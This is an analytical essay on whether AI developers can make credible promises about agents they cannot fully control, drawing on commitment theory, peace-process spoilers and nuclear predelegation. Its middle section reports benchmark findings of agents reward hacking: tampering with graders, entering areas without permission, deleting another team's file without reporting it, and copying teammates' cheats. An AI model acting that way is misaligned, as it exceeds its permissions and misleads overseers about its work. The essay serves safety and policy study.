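# Can an AI developer credibly commit when it cannot fully control its deployed models?

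## What makes a promise credible, and what changes without full control

A commitment is a promise or threat about one's own future conduct, made to change what another party does now. A builder promises to finish in June so that the client will pay a deposit in January. A government threatens to retaliate so that its neighbour will not cross the border. A commitment is credible if the other party has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. Much work in economics and international relations is about where such reasons come from, and most of it concerns people and governments, who may lie or change their minds but generally do what they have decided to do.

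Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) promise governments, customers and the public that their models will behave in some ways and not in others. Many of these models now work as AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps and actions with little human direction, and no developer fully controls what its agents do. A promise about them can therefore fail in two ways, which outsiders may be unable to tell apart. The developer may stop wanting to keep the promise, as any promisor may, or it may try to keep the promise but have its agents do something else.

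### Promises that the promisor will not want to keep

Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shaped much of the later theory, treated commitment as a matter of limiting one's own future choices. In one of his examples, a kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will then go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, and might even mean it, but nothing would hold him to the promise once he was free, so it is worthless. Schelling proposed that the victim give the kidnapper something to use against him, such as proof of a crime the victim had committed. The victim would then have a reason to stay silent after his release.

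Political scientists say a commitment problem exists when a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot assure the other that it will keep its part. The idea matters most in the study of war. War harms every side that fights it, so there should be some settlement beforehand that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what keeps rational leaders from finding it. Part of his answer was that no authority stands above states to enforce their bargains, and that some bargains fail because a party "would have an incentive to renege on the terms". Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, defined the problem in nearly the same way but worried that the term would become a catch-all label. He showed that several kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

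The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism in Powell's model. Two states divide an income of 1 each year, and the future stream of that income is worth 10 today. A war would destroy a tenth of the stream and give the winner the rest permanently. The rising state would have a 20% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which leaves the rising state with 1.8. A permanent split worth 7.5 to the declining state and 2.5 to the rising state would be better for both. But next year the rising state could expect 6.3 from a war, so it would no longer accept a share worth 2.5. The declining state foresees this and attacks now, because even if the rising state hands over the entire income this year, waiting is worth only about 4.3 to the declining state, compared with 7.2 from attacking.

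Nobody in this example is misinformed, and the rising state may be sincere when it makes its offer. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in what one side could secure by force exceeds what the two sides together save by not fighting. Here the shift is worth about 3.9 and peace saves 1. Reputation cannot always save the deal either. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead before the next round.

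All of this theory is about what the promisor will want. Fearon remarks in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, if cumbersome, name for his subject, because he treats each state as a single actor that does what it decides. One of Powell's models splits the state into two factions, and the one in power may choose a war because winning would help it stay in power. The factions want different things, but the model still assumes that the faction in power controls the army.

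### When the promisor tries and fails

Control, in the sense needed here, is how reliably a party's agents, human or AI, act as that party intends. To see what it does to a promise, let w be the chance that the promisor still wants to keep its word when the time comes, and let c be the chance that its agents comply when it tries to make them. The chance that the promise holds is then

q = w × c.

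(This leaves out lucky cases in which the agents comply although the promisor has given up on the promise.)

Now take the promisee, the party that must decide whether to rely on the promise. Suppose a kept promise is worth B to it, a broken one costs it L, and turning the deal down leaves it at zero. Relying on the promise is worth qB − (1 − q)L on average. That is positive only if

q > L/(B + L).

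If B is 10 and L is 40, the promisee needs q to exceed 0.8. Suppose the promisor is very likely sincere, with w = 0.95, and its agents comply four times in five, so c = 0.8. Then q is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The promisee would lose 2 on average by accepting, so it declines even though the promisor is very likely sincere.

More sincerity would not help this promisor, because even with w at 1, q only reaches 0.8, which leaves the promisee indifferent. Since w can never exceed 1, q can never exceed c, so control limits credibility however sincere the promisor is. How much this limit matters depends on the stakes. If a breach would harm the promisee no more than a kept promise would benefit it, q need only exceed one half, and fairly loose control is enough. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, q must exceed 0.99, and a promisor with c = 0.98 should expect a refusal even if everyone trusts its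 intentions.

This failure is a commitment problem in the broad sense that one side cannot assure the other. It falls outside Fearon's definition, in which the promisor has an incentive to renege, because the deal fails even when the promisor has no such incentive (w = 1).

Schelling argued that imperfect control can make threats more credible. A state may not be believed if it threatens to start a nuclear war on purpose, since that would be suicidal. It can more plausibly threaten to let a crisis continue until war might start by accident. Imperfect control doesn't help a peaceful promise in this way, because the recipient wants assurance that accidents will not happen.

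### What a penalty can and cannot do

The standard remedy for a weak commitment is to penalize breaking it. In the gunslinger example from the theory of war, a "sheriff" who punished the gunslinger for shooting would solve the problem completely, because the gunslinger controls his own finger. A penalty affects w by giving the promisor a reason to keep wanting to comply after the original reason has gone.

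A penalty can raise c only if the promisor can buy more control. Suppose the developer in the example could raise c from 0.8 to 0.9 by spending 3, perhaps on better training or closer monitoring. If it is sincere, this lowers its chance of a breach by 0.1, which is worth the money if a breach costs it more than 30. A penalty of 40 would therefore make the developer spend the money, but a penalty of 20 would not. With w still at 0.95, the spending raises q to 0.855 and the deal goes through.

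Suppose instead that no known method gets c above 0.8. Raising the penalty from 40 to 4,000 then does not change how the agents behave, and the developer can expect to pay one time in five for something it tried to prevent. A careful developer will refuse to sign. Those still willing may be poor promisors, either because they have few assets to lose or because they overestimate their own control.

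A developer can nearly always gain some control by using the model less. It can give its agents fewer permissions, run fewer of them, or keep the model off the market. This reduces revenue, but a severe enough penalty could make it worthwhile. The developer loses this option once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run it.

### Promises of result, of conduct and to pay

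How much a lack of control matters depends on what the developer has promised.

A promise of result is a promise that something will or will not happen, such as "our models will not attack other people's computers". The developer keeps it only if its agents comply, so it depends entirely on c, and the whole calculation above applies.

A promise of conduct commits the developer to taking certain steps, whatever the outcome. The developer might promise to test every model before release, report serious incidents within three days, and withdraw any model that fails a given test. People at the company can do these things even if they cannot fully control the model, so the promise rests mainly on w. But it also depends on control to the extent that the developer delegates these steps to AI agents. If agents run the tests and write the incident reports, "we will test and report" is partly a promise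 about what agents will do.

Promises of conduct also make a breach easier to interpret. A company that skips a test it could easily have run reveals something about its willingness to keep the promise, whereas an agent's misbehavior doesn't show whether the company was unwilling or unable to prevent it. Peace agreements have the same problem when signatories cannot restrain their own extremists. But the promisee may not care about the steps. If an agent wipes a hospital's records, the hospital is no better off because the developer ran every test on its list. The agents' behavior is still uncertain, and the hospital now bears that risk instead of the developer.

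In a promise to pay, the developer agrees to compensate the other party if the result fails. Whether it pays depends on its willingness and its funds, while c determines only how often it owes payment. Compensation also reduces the promisee's loss. In the running example, a guaranteed payment of 10 lowers L from 40 to 30 and the required q to 0.75, so the promisor with q = 0.76 now gets its deal. This works for losses that money can make good.

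### How partial control is at present

Available measurements put c well below 1 for current models, and they differ enormously from one model to another. If c were very close to 1, most of this would matter little in practice.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a behaviour known as reward hacking. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent can cheat by interfering with the program that grades it, meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or going somewhere it has no permission to go. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space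 in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. The highest rates Faisal reports are 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise.

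These rates come from scenarios meant to test for cheating, in a benchmark Gray Swan built to measure hazards, and not from ordinary use. Everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat, which would make the rate in ordinary use lower. An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the rate in ordinary use higher. Cheating on a task is only one of the things a developer might promise to prevent, so a model's cheating rate is evidence about c for other promises but does not measure it.

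Reports from everyday use cannot show how often agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described on public sites, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. Nobody has verified these incidents and, more importantly, nobody knows how many millions of runs passed without one. The reports still make it hard to believe that agents misbehave only in laboratories.

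There is some evidence that developers can gain more control over their models by spending more on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, without prompting any of them to cheat. It treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss instances. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect this behaviour, and that capability alone does not explain it. If so, a penalty could help by making developers spend more on such training, though it is unclear how far the rate of cheating would fall or how much that would cost.

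### "Never" and "rarely"

A cheating rate of 0.8% means good control on a single task, but developers run their agents many times. If each run independently carries the same risk r, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for two of the measured rates and for a much lower, hypothetical one.

| Chance of failure in one run | At least one in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs |
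|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (the GPT-6.2 Astra rate) | 8% | 55% | 99.97% |
| 4.1% (the Claude Fable 5.2 rate) | 34% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001% (hypothetical) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

"Our agent will rarely do this" and "our agent will never do this" are different promises, and evidence for one can be evidence against the other. In the earlier example, the promisee required q to exceed 0.8. If the promise is "never", c is the chance that every run goes well, and at the 0.8% failure rate it falls below 0.8 by the 28th run. From then on, even a perfectly sincere developer cannot get the deal. To be 99% sure of no failure in 1,000 runs, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000, some 800 times lower than the best score in Gray Swan's test.

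The independence assumption may not hold. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from one scenario in which the agent cheats 20% of the time and 24 in which it never does. A customer whose work always resembles that one scenario would then encounter cheating within the week, while a customer with no such work would go thousands of runs without any.

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the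 others.

This kind of contagion leaves the chance of a first failure about the same, because agents have nothing to copy until one of them cheats, but it makes further failures more likely after that. The first cheat already breaks a promise of "never", so contagion matters mainly for a developer that promised "rarely". That developer was counting on failures to happen one at a time, and Vaid's agents cheated in clusters.

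## Peace agreements signed by leaders who cannot restrain their extremists

Leaders who negotiate an end to a civil war often speak for people they only partly control. A rebel commander may sincerely sign a ceasefire while a rival faction that wanted total victory keeps planting bombs. Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, used the term "spoilers" for factions that see a negotiated peace as a threat to their power or worldview and use violence to stop it. He considered them the greatest source of risk in peacemaking.

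Walter's *Designing Transitions from Civil War* examines 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. The combatants opened formal talks in 17 of them, and signed and carried out a settlement in only eight of those. The figures don't show how many of the other talks spoilers wrecked. But an attack during a peace process leaves the other side wondering whether the leaders who promised peace were unwilling or unable to prevent it.

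### Why extremists attack when peace is near

In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), Kydd and Walter built a game-theoretic model of this situation, in which each party chooses its best action given what it expects the others to do. A government answerable to its public must decide whether to go through with a deal it negotiated with moderate leaders, while extremists in the moderates' own camp want the deal to fail. The moderates know whether they intend to keep their word, but the government does not and has few ways to find out. As Kydd and Walter explain in a later article, *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), the government can see whether an attack happens but often cannot see how hard the moderates tried to prevent it.

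The extremists are too weak to defeat the government, so they try to change what it believes. Their best opportunity comes when relations are improving, because they would lose the support of ordinary people who are tired of fighting after a settlement. Kydd and Walter give the example of the Iranian radicals who took Americans hostage in Tehran in 1979, three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister met the US national security adviser and was photographed shaking his hand. An attack at such a moment succeeds if it persuades the government that the moderates "will not or cannot stop terrorism".

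The main result of *Sabotaging the Peace* is that extremists are most likely to derail a peace process when the government believes the moderates are strong. In the model, an attack derails the process by reducing the government's trust in the moderates' intentions. If the government believes the moderates could have stopped the attack, it has more reason to suspect that they chose not to. An attack reveals little about the intentions of moderates who are known to be weak, even though they are less able to prevent the next one.

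### What one breach does to trust

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how large this difference can be. Let t be the government's trust, meaning the probability it gives to the moderates' being trustworthy. Let a be the chance of a breach in a given year if they are trustworthy, and b the chance if they are not. Then

trust after a breach = ta / (ta + (1 − t)b).

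In an invented example, t = 0.7 and b = 0.6. If trustworthy moderates have strong control, so that a is 0.05, one breach reduces trust to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.18), or about 0.16. If they have weak control and a is 0.4, the same breach reduces trust to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61. Six breaches in six years would damage trust in moderates with weak control roughly as much as one breach damages trust in those with strong control.

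The government needs to trust the other side's intentions, but it also wants to know whether the next year will pass without a breach, so it must allow for accidents as well as bad faith.

| | Strong control | Weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before any breach | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a year without a breach | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Trust after one breach | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Chance that the next year passes without a breach | 0.49 | 0.52 |

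The strong moderates have much more to offer than the weak ones before any breach, but slightly less after one. By the acceptance condition in the previous section, a government that would lose as much from a breach as it gains from a quiet year needs the chance of a quiet year to be above one half. It would sign with either group, but after one breach it would abandon the strong moderates and stay with the weak ones.

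High initial trust gives some protection. If t had been 0.95, a breach by moderates with strong control would have left trust at 0.61, the same as for the weak moderates in the table. If the government were completely certain of the moderates' good faith, an attack could not change its mind. Spoilers therefore need the government to have some doubt, and few governments are completely certain after a long war.

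### The Oslo years

Kydd and Walter's main evidence comes from the Oslo peace process. In September 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), led by Yasser Arafat, signed an accord that gave Palestinians control of the Gaza Strip and the city of Jericho. The PLO promised to stop terrorism. Hamas, an Islamist group that rejected the accord, set off its first bombs three weeks later and killed three people in about a month. Israel and the PLO continued to carry out the deal.

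In a poll just before the signing, 75% of Israelis said violence would increase, although most of them supported the accord. In 1994 only 35% thought the PLO could control terrorism after it took over Gaza and Jericho. Shimon Peres, one of the Israeli leaders behind the accord, often said that Israel did not expect complete success from the PLO but wanted "100 percent effort". In the terms used earlier, he was treating the PLO's promise of result as a promise of conduct. Arafat arrested some Hamas members, and that seems to have been enough for a while.

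In January 1996, Arafat won the first Palestinian election with 88% of the vote. Turnout was highest in Gaza, where Hamas was based. He now looked to Israelis like a leader who could take on Hamas without losing Palestinian support. Hamas began a bombing campaign in late February that killed dozens of people within weeks. Support for the peace process fell further than it had after any earlier wave of attacks, and in May the Labor government that had negotiated the accord lost power to Benjamin Netanyahu's hard-line Likud party. Kydd and Walter conclude that many Israelis had come to see Arafat as unwilling, rather than unable, to restrain Hamas.

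The sequence fits the model, but also other explanations. The bombs of 1996 killed far more people than those of 1993, and they hit the big cities, whereas the attacks of spring 1994 had concentrated on settlers in the occupied territories. Such a campaign might have turned Israelis against the process whatever they thought of Arafat's strength. Hamas also had a motive to retaliate, because Israel had killed its chief bomb-maker in January 1996. Kydd and Walter answer that Palestinian violence did not generally follow Israeli violence as retaliation, but the data they cite stop in 1995, before that killing.

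In *Spoiling Inside and Out*, Pearlman interprets such attacks as part of a contest within one camp, where groups negotiate or spoil partly to compete with their own rivals for leadership. On this account, Hamas would have had reason to bomb around the time of an accord even if no Israeli drew a conclusion about Arafat from the attack. This changes the explanation of the timing but not the Bayesian argument, because the government updates on the breach whatever the bomber's motive.

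Evidence from a wider set of civil wars supports the part of the theory about weak control. Many of these wars involve several rebel groups, some of which sign a settlement while others stay out. Nilsson, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found that violence by the excluded groups did not make the signatories less likely to keep to the peace. Her explanation is that the signatories knew who was still fighting when they signed and had already allowed for the violence. Nobody had promised that the excluded groups would stop fighting, so their attacks gave little evidence about whether the signatories would keep their own promises.

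### Claiming strength first and weakness afterwards

A party that makes a promise has reason to overstate its control before the deal and understate it after a breach. In the example, if the government believes the moderates' claim of strong control before the deal, it puts the chance of a quiet year at 0.79 instead of 0.54. If it believes their claim of weak control after a breach, its trust in them is 0.61 instead of 0.16. Both claims benefit untrustworthy sides as well as honest ones, so neither is worth much without evidence. A company that sells AI agents has the same incentives, which is a reason to compare what OpenAI said before and after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

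Weak moderates sometimes do better by admitting their weakness. Suppose the government needs a chance above 0.5. If the moderates admit they are weak, the government puts the chance at 0.54, so they get the deal, and at 0.52 after a first breach, so they keep it. If they claim to be strong and the government believes them, they get the deal but lose it at the first breach, when the government lowers the chance to 0.49.

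When the stakes are higher, weak moderates lose the deal if they admit they are weak. A government that would lose one and a half times as much from a breach as it would gain from a quiet year needs the chance of a quiet year to be above 0.6. Weak moderates who exaggerate their control get the deal, but have a 40% chance of losing it within the year even if they do everything they can. The temptation to overstate control is therefore greatest where a breach would do the most harm, so a promisee with a lot at stake should give the least weight to assurances of control that it cannot check.

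The promisee can partly protect itself by requiring the promisor to say in advance how many breaches to expect. A low estimate helps the promisor get the deal but makes later breaches harder to excuse. If the promisor predicts one breach in 20 years and has three in the first five, it has either misjudged its own people or misled the promisee. Either way, the promisee has reason to rely on it less.

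The promisee can also look for evidence that does not come from the promisor. In the 1990s, Israelis had evidence of Arafat's weakness, since they could see how few police he had and which towns he did not yet run. The election then gave them evidence of his strength. Arafat could hardly have played it down, because he needed Palestinians to see him as strong even if he wanted Israelis to see him as weak.

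### Punishing a breach of unknown cause

When a promisee cannot tell why a breach happened, always forgiving lets the other side stop trying and blame accidents, but always punishing will sometimes punish a partner who did everything possible to prevent the breach.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this choice in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm would profit by secretly producing more. The firms can see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price could mean either that a firm cheated or that demand was weak.

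In the model, the firms cooperate as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger. When it drops below, they start a price war, returning to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods before resuming the agreement. If the trigger and the length of the price war are set correctly, cheating is unprofitable, so no firm cheats and every price war follows weak demand. The firms can work this out, but they still have to carry out the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they ever waived the punishment on the grounds that nobody had cheated.

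The losses from such a scheme depend heavily on control. Suppose a signatory to the peace agreement would gain 10 a year by no longer restraining its extremists. The other side temporarily suspends the agreement after every breach, and each suspension loses the signatory S. If the signatory has strong control, giving up restraint raises the yearly chance of a breach from 0.05 to 0.6. To deter that, 0.55 × S must be at least 10, so S must be a little over 18. A signatory that keeps restraining its extremists will still suffer a suspension about one year in 20, an average loss of about 0.9 a year.

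With weak control, giving up raises the chance of a breach only from 0.4 to 0.6. Giving up saves the signatory 10 a year, so deterring it requires 0.2 × S to be at least 10, which means the penalty S must be at least 50. With a penalty of 50, a signatory that keeps trying is still penalized two years in five and loses an average of 20 a year. That is twice what it could save by giving up, and 22 times what an equally honest signatory with strong control would lose. The signatory with weak control should refuse the terms unless peace is worth a great deal to it.

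Peace processes have a further difficulty that the cartel does not, because someone may be trying to end them. Hamas wanted the talks to stop, so if Israel had suspended them after every attack, it would have given Hamas what it wanted and a reason to attack again. AI agents seem closer to weak demand, which can set off a price war without anyone intending it. Nothing in the cheating that Gray Swan and Vaid recorded suggests that the agents wanted to get their developers punished. But outsiders who wanted an agreement on AI to fail might still try to trick an agent into breaking it, and a rule of automatic suspension would give them a reason to try.

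Investigating breaches can work better than either automatic response. Suppose inspectors investigate each breach by the side with weak control. They clear an honest signatory nine times in ten and wrongly clear one that has stopped trying one time in ten. Honest signatories are then suspended in 4% of years, and those that have stopped trying in 54%. A penalty of 20 per suspension is enough to deter signatories from giving up, and an honest signatory loses an average of 0.8 a year, down from 20. The inspectors make a signatory's effort visible, so punishment falls mostly on those who deserve it, even though the inspections prevent no attacks.

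Hamas launched ten attacks between July and October 1998, but Netanyahu and Arafat still signed the Wye agreement, under which Israel was to withdraw from a further 13% of the West Bank. Each withdrawal depended on Palestinian security steps, such as arresting suspects and collecting weapons, which the US Central Intelligence Agency was to verify. Kydd and Walter credit these terms with rebuilding some Israeli trust, although public pressure on Netanyahu also helped and attacks had been rare for two years. Israel carried out the first withdrawal but suspended the rest that December.

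An outside power can also punish violations itself, which Kydd and Walter think is better than monitoring alone. Stedman likewise argues that whether spoilers succeed or fail depends on the role international actors play as "custodians of peace".

### Whether to help or to punish

Scholars of international law have had a version of this argument about treaties in general. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) objected to the common assumption that states break treaties whenever it suits them. They argued that no measurement could establish either this assumption or its opposite, so scholars have to choose one as a starting point. They preferred to assume that states tend to keep their agreements, and that most violations are not calculated decisions to cheat.

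Chayes and Chayes traced many treaty violations to ambiguity and incapacity. Treaty language often leaves room for honest disagreement about what it forbids. A government may also lack the money, expertise or administration to do what it promised, particularly when the treaty is about private behavior. A state that agrees to cut pollution does not run the factories, so it has to pass a law and get thousands of other people to obey it. Even rich states with competent regulators cannot be sure of the result. Chayes and Chayes also cited time, since the social and economic changes a treaty requires may take years. They concluded that a treaty needs an acceptable overall level of compliance, not a perfect one, and that clearer rules and practical help will usually achieve more than sanctions.

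Scholars agree that states mostly comply with international law, but disagree about why. Simmons, who reviewed the research in 1998, points out that even some leading realists, who see international politics as a contest for power, accept that compliance is fairly widespread.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, largely accepted that states comply with treaties despite little enforcement, but rejected the advice to do without enforcement. States often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. If a country's boats would have landed 90 tons of fish without a treaty, a limit of 95 tons will produce perfect compliance with no enforcement and save no fish. Downs and his colleagues measured the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what states do. A deeper agreement gives each party more to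 gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. Compliance with shallow treaties therefore cannot show that deep ones would survive without the threat of punishment.

The threat of punishment can help an agreement hold even if the text doesn't mention it. According to Dai, a political scientist who has studied how treaties work without formal sanctions, Downs and his colleagues showed that some US-Soviet arms control agreements had no formal means of enforcement but held partly because each side expected punishment after any dramatic violation.

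The suspension example shows how the two positions fit together. The penalty needed to deter cheating was the temptation divided by the amount that cheating adds to the chance of a breach. Downs and his colleagues focus on the temptation, which grows with the depth of the agreement. Chayes and Chayes focus on parties that would often breach the agreement even if they tried to comply, so that cheating adds little to the chance of a breach. Help is the sensible response when an agreement is shallow and the parties are merely incapable. If the agreement is deep and the parties have good control, punishment works and seldom falls on honest parties. A deep agreement between parties with poor control is hard to enforce, because the penalty has to be very large and honest parties will often suffer it.

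An AI developer's promise never to let its agents do some profitable but dangerous thing would be a case of this kind. A clean record may mean little at first, because a developer that has never broken a promise about its models may have promised only what the models were already doing.

Incapacity is also partly a choice, so it does not excuse every failure. A government that cannot police its factories may have chosen not to pay for inspectors, and in early 2001 Israelis noticed that Arafat was releasing jailed members of Hamas. A promisee that accepts "we could not prevent it" the first time can therefore reasonably attach conditions, such as more police by a set date. For an AI developer, the conditions could be closer monitoring of its agents and fewer permissions for them until the monitoring improves. Even a party with very little control can keep these promises, because they concern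 its own conduct.

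## Nuclear weapons: advance orders to commanders and the 1971 accidents agreement

A president has far more control over the generals he entrusts with nuclear weapons than Arafat had over the leaders of Hamas, whom he had not chosen and could not give orders to. The president appoints the generals, writes their instructions and can dismiss them. But a surprise attack could kill him or cut him off just when they needed an order. In the 1950s US President Dwight Eisenhower prepared for this by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a further order, a practice called predelegation.

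### What Eisenhower authorized

Eisenhower began with air defense, where commanders would have the least time. In April 1956 he approved the use of atomic weapons against attacking aircraft, and the armed forces adopted procedures for it that December, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. (The Joint Chiefs of Staff, or JCS, are the country's most senior military officers.) These weapons would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, so using one by mistake would have been less likely to start a war than mistakenly striking Soviet soil.

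In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorization, which also covered attacks on US forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Officials took two and a half years to turn it into orders. These went to the commanders of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Archive is a research institute in Washington that gets government documents declassified and publishes them. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, report that up to seven commanders held such authority between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s.

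A commander could act if there was no time to ask the president or no way to reach him. The order to Strategic Air Command applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision (State Department, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). The authority ended as soon as a commander could reach the president or his successor.

According to a 1964 White House summary published by the National Security Archive, commanders could attack incoming bombers or submarines about to launch missiles without consulting anyone. In other cases, they had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as they could while preserving their command. If the Soviet Union attacked US forces overseas and the president could not be reached, a commander could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but could not automatically strike Soviet territory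 unless the United States was also under attack.

The instructions excluded minor clashes. But apart from a reference to missiles, they did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces abroad (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). If tanks from the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany, the US commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

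A commander who lost contact with Washington also had to judge whether the United States had been attacked. The Atlantic commander's orders required him to identify every possible means of communication in advance. He could assume an attack had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible.

An example with invented numbers shows why the extra channels mattered. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, and an attack would certainly cut communications. If ordinary faults also cut them one day in 10,000, a commander who hears nothing should put the chance of an attack at about 9%. If he has so many independent channels that faults silence all of them only one day in 10 million, the chance rises to 99%. The order's safety therefore depended on the quality of the telephone and radio links as well as the commander's judgment.

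### Authority that passes further down

Eisenhower worried about who else might get this authority. At a meeting in June 1958, he said that delegating it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". That December, he insisted that nobody pass it to lower levels, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. He edited the draft instructions himself and told Thomas Gates, then deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. Only six or seven people were to read them, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

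Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department analyst, said the authority spread anyway. According to *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), in The Press, he told a news conference about a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who in 1960 had 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. Ellsberg said the major believed he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China. In his book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg wrote that Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, had passed his own authority on to subordinates.

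The declassified documents confirm that Eisenhower delegated authority and opposed delegating it further, but the account of what Felt did rests mainly on Ellsberg. According to WhoWhatWhy's *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War*, his original papers are lost, and he reconstructed the history from notes and memory. The major's story does not show that he had formal authority, but it is still worrying, because an officer who has the bombs and sincerely believes he may use them is dangerous whether or not he is right.

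The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people hold the authority. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of using it wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful use in 15 years is about 10% with seven commanders. If each commander shares the authority with ten subordinates, the chance rises to more than two thirds. These numbers are again invented, but they show how Eisenhower could reasonably trust his seven commanders and still refuse to let them share the authority.

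Relying on even the top commanders carried some risk. General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command for much of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. The instructions Eisenhower later approved allowed a response to an attack, and nothing in their published parts allows a commander to strike first because he expects one.

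### A threat and an assurance

Predelegation supported the threat that the Soviet Union would face retaliation even if it destroyed Washington. It also undermined the assurance, which Americans and their allies took for granted, that only the president could start a nuclear war.

If a surprise attack left the president with a 30% chance of being able to give an order, the chance of retaliation without predelegation would be 30%. If commanders who could not reach him would retaliate 90% of the time, predelegation would raise it to 93% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9). That is a much stronger deterrent, provided the Soviet leaders know about it. If they think there is only a 10% chance that such orders exist, they will put the chance of retaliation at about 36%. The United States would then run the full risk of a commander's mistake for about a tenth of the added deterrence.

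The encyclopedia article *Pre delegation authority* reports that Ellsberg found the secrecy paradoxical for this reason. The secret was never complete, since LeMay's successor, General Thomas Power, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons, and Ellsberg spoke publicly in 1977. The historian David Rosenberg discussed the instructions in print in 1983, but the Archive published the first documents only in 1998. Soviet planners may have guessed long before then that commanders had this authority, because predelegation is an obvious answer to the threat of a surprise attack. But predelegation is a weaker deterrent when the enemy can only guess at it than when the enemy has good evidence of it.

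Secrecy had some military value. A nuclear air-defense missile can stop a bomber even if the bomber's pilot doesn't expect it, and publishing the details could have helped an enemy defeat the system. Feaver and Geers conclude that revealing some of the policy helps deterrence, but that too much detail helps the attacker. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to hide the procedures, but a weaker reason to hide the policy's existence.

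The stronger reasons for secrecy seem to have been about protecting the assurance. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that if allied governments learned of the instructions, they would try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel US forces. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation. President Lyndon Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had renewed Eisenhower's instructions that March. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

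Johnson's advisers had doubts about the arrangement. Bundy had warned President John F. Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He still recommended renewing the instructions in 1964. Without them, one well-aimed attack might have prevented any retaliation.

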